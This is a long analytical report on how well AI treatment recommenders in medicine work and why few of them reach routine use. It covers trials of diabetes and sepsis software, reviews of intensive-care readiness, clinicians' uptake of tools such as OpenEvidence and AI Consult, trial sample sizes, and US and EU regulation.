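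The McGill participants may have had more to gain, because the trial admitted only people with poorly controlled diabetes. They also overrode only 41 of 504 recommendations. HbA1c improved, but time in range did not. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the sensors were imprecise and the trial too small to detect a change in time in range. The app group reported 22 adverse events, compared with 4 in the other group. Most were colds and other respiratory infections, and none was severe low blood sugar.

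The successful and failed trials had more similar results than those labels suggest. For example, neither the PEPPER trial nor the iNCDSS trial showed that the software improved glucose control. Patients spent 4.1 percentage points more time in range with PEPPER and 2.7 points more with iNCDSS, and neither gain was statistically significant. The PEPPER trial counts as a failure because it aimed to show an improvement, while the iNCDSS trial succeeded because it aimed to show only that the software was not much worse than specialists.

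The care patients would otherwise receive seems to matter at least as much as how quickly the outcome appears. In a trial by Rodrigues and colleagues, a voice assistant told people with type 2 diabetes how to adjust their insulin at home, using fixed rules that clinicians had approved. Over eight weeks, it made an average of 7.3 adjustments per patient, while clinicians made 1.6 in the comparison group. Glucose reached the target in 81% of patients with the assistant and 25% without it. The trial was small and relied on patients' own reports, but the difference is large. The rules were simple, so the benefit probably came from adjusting the dose more often.

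Better decisions in primary care have not readily led to healthier patients. In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) found ten studies of AI systems published up to the end of 2025, six of them randomised. Only two of the trials measured outcomes such as symptoms or function, and neither showed a benefit. In one, 12% of children with asthma had a flare-up when clinicians used the software and 15% when they did not, but the trial included only 184 children, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

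The other trial, SupportPrim, suggests that a recommender could make care worse. The software helped physiotherapists treat muscle and joint pain by finding similar past patients. Function improved by a meaningful amount in 59.7% of patients with the software and 70.3% without it (odds ratio 0.41, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.85). The main measure, patients' overall sense of improvement, did not differ between the groups. Physiotherapists used the tool little, and mostly to confirm what they already planned, so it is hard to see how it could have caused so much harm. The result may be partly due to chance. Jain and colleagues found that few studies were designed to measure harms, so similar problems elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

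Eight of Munoz and colleagues' ten intensive care trials improved some aspect of care, such as how closely staff followed a protocol, but most had no consistent effect on patients. Two trials did report fewer deaths. One tested a model that predicts sepsis and the other tested an early-warning system. Both systems alerted staff to patients in danger and left staff to choose the treatment. A benefit is therefore possible even for survival, which is much harder to improve than a glucose reading.

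An outcome that appears quickly and is measured often mainly makes an effect easier to detect. Ying and colleagues needed about 150 patients to compare glucose control, while a trial of AI Consult's effect on deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000. The lack of a proven benefit in primary care is therefore weak evidence that the advice is useless. Better glucose readings over five days also do little to show that patients will have fewer complications years later.

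### No published trial of sepsis dosing advice

There appears to be no published randomised trial of software that recommends fluid or vasopressor doses for sepsis. The sepsis model in the review by Munoz and colleagues predicts the illness, and the San Diego software generates comments on care after the patient has left. New dosing systems continue to appear without a trial. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed a steroid dosing system using one database of past patients and tested it on another.

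A trial of the AI Clinician would have to be large. Its developers expected it to reduce mortality by a tenth. If 22.5% of patients would otherwise die, as in the Boston data, a trial would need about 5,200 patients in each group to detect that reduction with 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level.

A trial of the OVISS rule for starting vasopressin could be smaller. The study's estimate implies a fall in mortality from about 41% to 36%, which a trial could detect with about 1,500 patients in each group. Such a trial would be roughly twice the size of CLOVERS, the American fluid trial, and would need more patients if the estimate is too optimistic, as seems likely.

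## Why few recommenders reach routine use

Sepsis dosing software is not unusual in lacking a published trial. Most treatment recommenders for intensive care never get beyond data about past patients.

### How many get past old records

*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) grades 1,263 studies from July 2020 to June 2024 on a nine-level readiness scale adapted from NASA. At level 5, a model is tested on data from a setting not used to develop it. At level 6, it runs silently, without showing clinicians its output. Levels 7 and 8 are tests in clinical use, and level 9 is routine use.

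| Type of study (rows overlap) | Total | Level 4 or below | Level 5 | Level 6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI for intensive care | 1,263 | 936 | 302 | 25 |
| Treatment recommendation | 49 | 36 | 13 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40 | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Language models | 30 | 16 | 14 | 0 |

No study of any kind reached level 9. Of the 25 that ran on live data, about half analysed images or video, and three aimed to improve mechanical ventilation. The review counts ventilation separately from treatment recommendation, so its count of zero for treatment recommendation may leave out some software that advises on ventilator settings.

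None of the 49 treatment recommenders in the review reached live use, but this is not enough to show that they do worse than other intensive care software. Only 2% of the other software reached live use, and at that rate there would be a 37% chance of finding none among 49. The review also counts papers, so it would miss a system that a company sold to hospitals without publishing a study.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, Otten, Jagesar and colleagues (2024) searched the literature up to March 2022 and found 36 papers, of which 30 described prototypes or models and six described validation. All of them reported that the software outperformed clinicians, but only on past data, so this result cannot help a hospital choose between systems. Otten and colleagues also rated the risk of bias as high throughout, mainly because of how the studies evaluated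 their policies.

Past data are also much easier to get than live data. Of the model-building studies in Berkhout and colleagues' review, 46% used a version of the openly available MIMIC database. A live study needs ethical approval, a connection to the hospital's records and staff time. Berkhout and colleagues also note that most funding goes to building new models. *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (Kildal, 2026) describes a Stockholm project that has had to arrange approvals, secure computing and live data extraction before testing anything on patients. The project is starting with one decision, when to take a patient off breathing support. Kildal also cites a count of only 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in clinical settings worldwide up to 2024.

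The sepsis software that has reached wards mostly detects the illness and leaves treatment to staff. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) describe a programme in five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with nurses and remote specialists. Compliance with the American sepsis standard rose from 68.4% to 78.3%, but how much the software contributed is unknown. The researchers found mostly retrospective evidence on software that tailors fluid to the patient.

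Mental health has a few more live examples. Auf, Svedberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of AI in Mental Health Services to Support Decision-Making*, screened 1,217 articles and found 12 (1%) on systems that had reached at least level 6. Many of the screened articles had nothing to do with such systems, so the 1% is not a success rate. Four of the 12 concerned the choice of treatment for depression. Three of those used simulated consultations or written cases, and the fourth tested feasibility over time in primary and specialist care.

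Research on treatment advice from language models is at a similar stage. *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations* (Medeiros Neto, Barros and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies, which mostly measured accuracy or asked experts for ratings, often using fictional patients. One study tested models on a single meningitis case, while another used 12 million patient records. Two studies scored how complete the answers were, but one used a continuous scale and the other a yes-or-no score, so even those results are hard to compare.

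### General-purpose tools have spread much faster

Meanwhile, American clinicians have quickly adopted OpenEvidence, which answers typed medical questions using published research. The number of clinicians using it each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to a *JAMA* study described in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026).

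*950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 33.1% of the queries concerned treatment and management and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. By the end of the study, the average user submitted 39.5 queries a month. If a third of those concerned treatment, the average user submitted about 13 treatment queries a month, which is probably a small fraction of the treatment decisions most clinicians make.

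Other usage figures are also easy to misread. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% said they used AI professionally, but this includes software that writes up notes. Fierce Healthcare, in *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*, reports that 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. The association's article, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, repeats an estimate by OpenEvidence that 40% of American doctors use its platform daily. That looks too high. If physicians make up the same share of monthly users as of all users, about 410,000 physicians used it in June 2026. That is about 40% of the country's roughly one million physicians, so the estimate is closer to monthly use than daily use.

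None of these numbers is evidence that anyone received a different treatment. The *JAMA* study did not check whether the answers were correct or what happened to patients. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early evaluations, found that the platform often reinforced clinicians' decisions instead of changing them. Reassuring clinicians may be useful, but it cannot improve a patient's outcome if the treatment stays the same, and it could make them less likely to correct a mistake.

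*OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the French-language site Iamedicale, reports that 90% of OpenEvidence users return from one month to the next, so clinicians evidently find the tool useful. The article also notes that three of the authors behind the study it covers work for OpenEvidence, and that the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. Depending on specialty, 35% to 88% of physicians' questions fell outside their own field, where they are less able to spot a wrong answer.

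The tool's fast uptake probably has a lot to do with how it fits into clinicians' work. They can sign up without waiting for a hospital to connect it to patient records, and they ask it questions only when they are unsure. A dosing recommender, by contrast, needs live patient data and advises clinicians who may already have decided what to do.

### How an effect shrinks between advice and patient

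A recommender can save a life only if its advice differs from what the clinician would have done, the clinician follows it, and the change helps. Each step reduces the overall effect:

change in mortality = share of patients with different advice × share of that advice followed × effect of each change.

Suppose 40% of patients die under usual care. Suppose also that the software's advice differs from the clinicians' plans for 20% of patients, that clinicians follow it for 30% of those, and that each change in treatment lowers that patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points. Overall mortality then falls by 0.20 × 0.30 × 5, or 0.3 percentage points, from 40% to 39.7%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 get different advice, 60 get different treatment and three fewer die.

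Five points is a large benefit for the patients concerned, but a trial would struggle to detect it. With 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates.

| Who is in the trial | Differing advice followed | Death rates compared | Patients per group |
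|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 40% and 39.7% | 418,000 |
| Everyone | 60% | 40% and 39.4% | 104,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 40% and 39% | 37,500 |
| Only patients whose advice differs | 30% | 40% and 38.5% | 16,600 |
| Only patients whose advice differs | 100% | 40% and 35% | 1,470 |

The trial in the top row would be more than 500 times the size of the CLOVERS fluid trial. Doubling the share of advice that clinicians follow cuts the required sample size to a quarter.

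Restricting the trial to patients for whom the software's advice differs from the clinician's plan helps even more, because the other 80% would receive the same treatment in both groups. Clinicians would have to record their plan before seeing the software's output, which is difficult in an emergency. Researchers would also have to screen about 83,000 patients per group to find 16,600 who qualify.

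A trial with death as its main outcome is unrealistic for most recommenders, and a null result, such as AI Consult's in Kenya, is weak evidence about the quality of the advice. Researchers can learn more by measuring how often the advice differs from clinicians' own decisions and how often clinicians follow it. They still need randomisation to estimate the effect of each change in treatment, preferably with an outcome that responds quickly and that earlier trials have linked to patients' health.

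A recommender that departs further from usual care could do more good, but the evidence for it is weaker. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* treats the distance between a recommender's policy and past practice as a sign of how much of the proposed intervention remains untested.

The overall adoption rate is a poor target for developers because it can include recommendations that match what the clinician already planned. In the example, the software agrees with clinicians about 800 of the 1,000 patients and changes treatment for another 60. Counting both groups as adopted gives an adoption rate of 86%, even though the software altered care for only 6% of patients. Doctors in the Shanghai insulin trial adopted 98.9% of recommendations, but that figure does not show how many doses they would have set differently without the software. The adoption rate among recommendations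 that differ from the clinician's plan is more useful.

Even that figure should not always be high. Suppose 120 of the 200 differing recommendations would each lower the patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, and the other 80 would each raise it by 5.

| What clinicians do with the 200 recommendations | Adoption rate | Lives saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all of them | 100% | 2 |
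| Follow 60 at random | 30% | 0.6 |
| Follow 60 of the good ones | 30% | 3 |

A manager who rewarded adoption would prefer the top row, though the bottom row saves more lives.

In practice, clinicians do not reliably separate good advice from bad. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports on 1,469 visits at the Kenyan clinics that use AI Consult. Reviewers judged that the model gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. In 8.0%, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient that the final version fully removed. The paper raises the concern that clinicians took up harmful and beneficial advice unevenly, and recommends local safeguards.

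The finding of harmful advice in 7.8% of visits is also hard to reconcile with the clinics' own check of 100 cases, which found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about one in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers almost certainly defined "unsafe" differently.

### What clinicians say stops them

Timing is a common complaint. In *Physicians' Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure* (2023), emergency physicians welcomed software that estimated patients' risk, but most never looked at the one place in the record where the estimate appeared. They wanted earlier prompts and several ways to reach it. In BETTER CARE-HF, another trial the paper cites, prompts appeared when doctors opened the record or ordered drugs, and twice as many patients got the recommended treatment as under usual care.

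Demands on a doctor's time also change during a shift. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. The study followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

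The odds that a doctor would open the software also fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes this to tiredness, which is plausible, but the department may also have been busier late in shifts, or the patients may have been different. The decline over four weeks could mean that the novelty wore off. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units.

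Clinicians also skip advice when they think they know the answer. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) studied the early version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to click to run. Over eight months in 2024, use rose from 4% to 47% of visits. In interviews, staff said they used it for difficult cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This saves time, but a clinician who is confident and wrong will not ask for help. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommend designs that do not depend on clinicians asking, like the later version of AI Consult.

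Long answers also discourage use. Clinicians complained that the original output was too long for a busy clinic, so the developers added a one-paragraph summary, which became by far the most popular option. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only 31% of responses, and those who never opened the tool rated none. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to why some clinicians don't use the tool.

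Missing context is harder to fix with a better interface. Kenyan staff pointed out that AI Consult's advice depended on how thoroughly they had written up the patient's history. Kildal writes that information in intensive care is scattered across several systems, and that the recorded data may miss things staff know. A clinician who can see that the software lacks an important fact has good reason to ignore its advice.

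Clinicians most resist unusual advice that comes without a visible reason. The nine clinicians and nurses in the London sepsis interviews by Micocci and colleagues wanted a clear rationale for the software's recommendations and preferred advice that matched their own view. Such a rationale is harder to give with reinforcement learning, because the system may recommend a dose based only on estimated outcomes across thousands of past stays, which a doctor can't check against the patient being treated.

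Responsibility for errors is part of the same difficulty. The London staff often wanted a colleague to confirm a decision when they were uncertain. Auf and colleagues cite a similar reluctance in mental health care to accept a second opinion from software unless another clinician has validated it. A doctor who follows a colleague's unusual suggestion can ask for the reasoning and share the blame if it goes wrong, but one who follows software may have to defend the decision alone. Asking a colleague every time would reduce this worry but use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

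These interviews are useful for finding problems, but they cannot establish how common each problem is because they covered only nine people in London. Clinicians may also be wrong about what would change their behaviour, since the explanations they ask for made little difference in the prescribing experiments.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from monitoring and testing devices. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support health professionals rather than patients. Those professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

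The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. For the last one, the agency advises developers to explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also flag important missing patient information. Advice for urgent decisions falls outside the exemption, since a clinician with minutes to act is unlikely to have time to check it. The revision loosened the policy on software that offers a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

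A sepsis dosing recommender would probably count as a medical device, because its advice is urgent and the basis for that advice is hard to review. Software that ranks antidepressants using published trials would be more likely to be exempt.

Exempt software needs no FDA review, so its makers do not have to show the agency that patients benefit. Many products that do count as devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A new type of device needs evidence that it is safe and effective for its stated use, but that evidence need not show longer survival or fewer complications. Berkhout and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI products in which only 9% included a prospective study for monitoring after launch, and fewer than 2% provided detailed scientific publications on safety and efficacy.

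The European Union has stricter formal requirements. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa, a medium-risk category. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and in class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Vasopressor advice would probably belong in class III. An independent body must assess software in any of these classes before it goes on sale.

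Developers must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe, performs as intended and has benefits that outweigh its risks. For class III devices, they must also run a clinical investigation, with some exceptions. However, the regulation counts a positive effect on how clinicians manage patients as a clinical benefit, as well as a positive effect on patients' health, and it does not require the investigation to be randomised. A developer could therefore comply without showing that patients do better when their doctors see the advice.

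The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will add requirements for most medical software of this kind from August 2027 at the earliest. Developers will have to manage the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the software so that people can oversee and override it. The people overseeing it must also be able to recognise their own tendency to trust it too much. These duties do not require developers to show that patients benefit.
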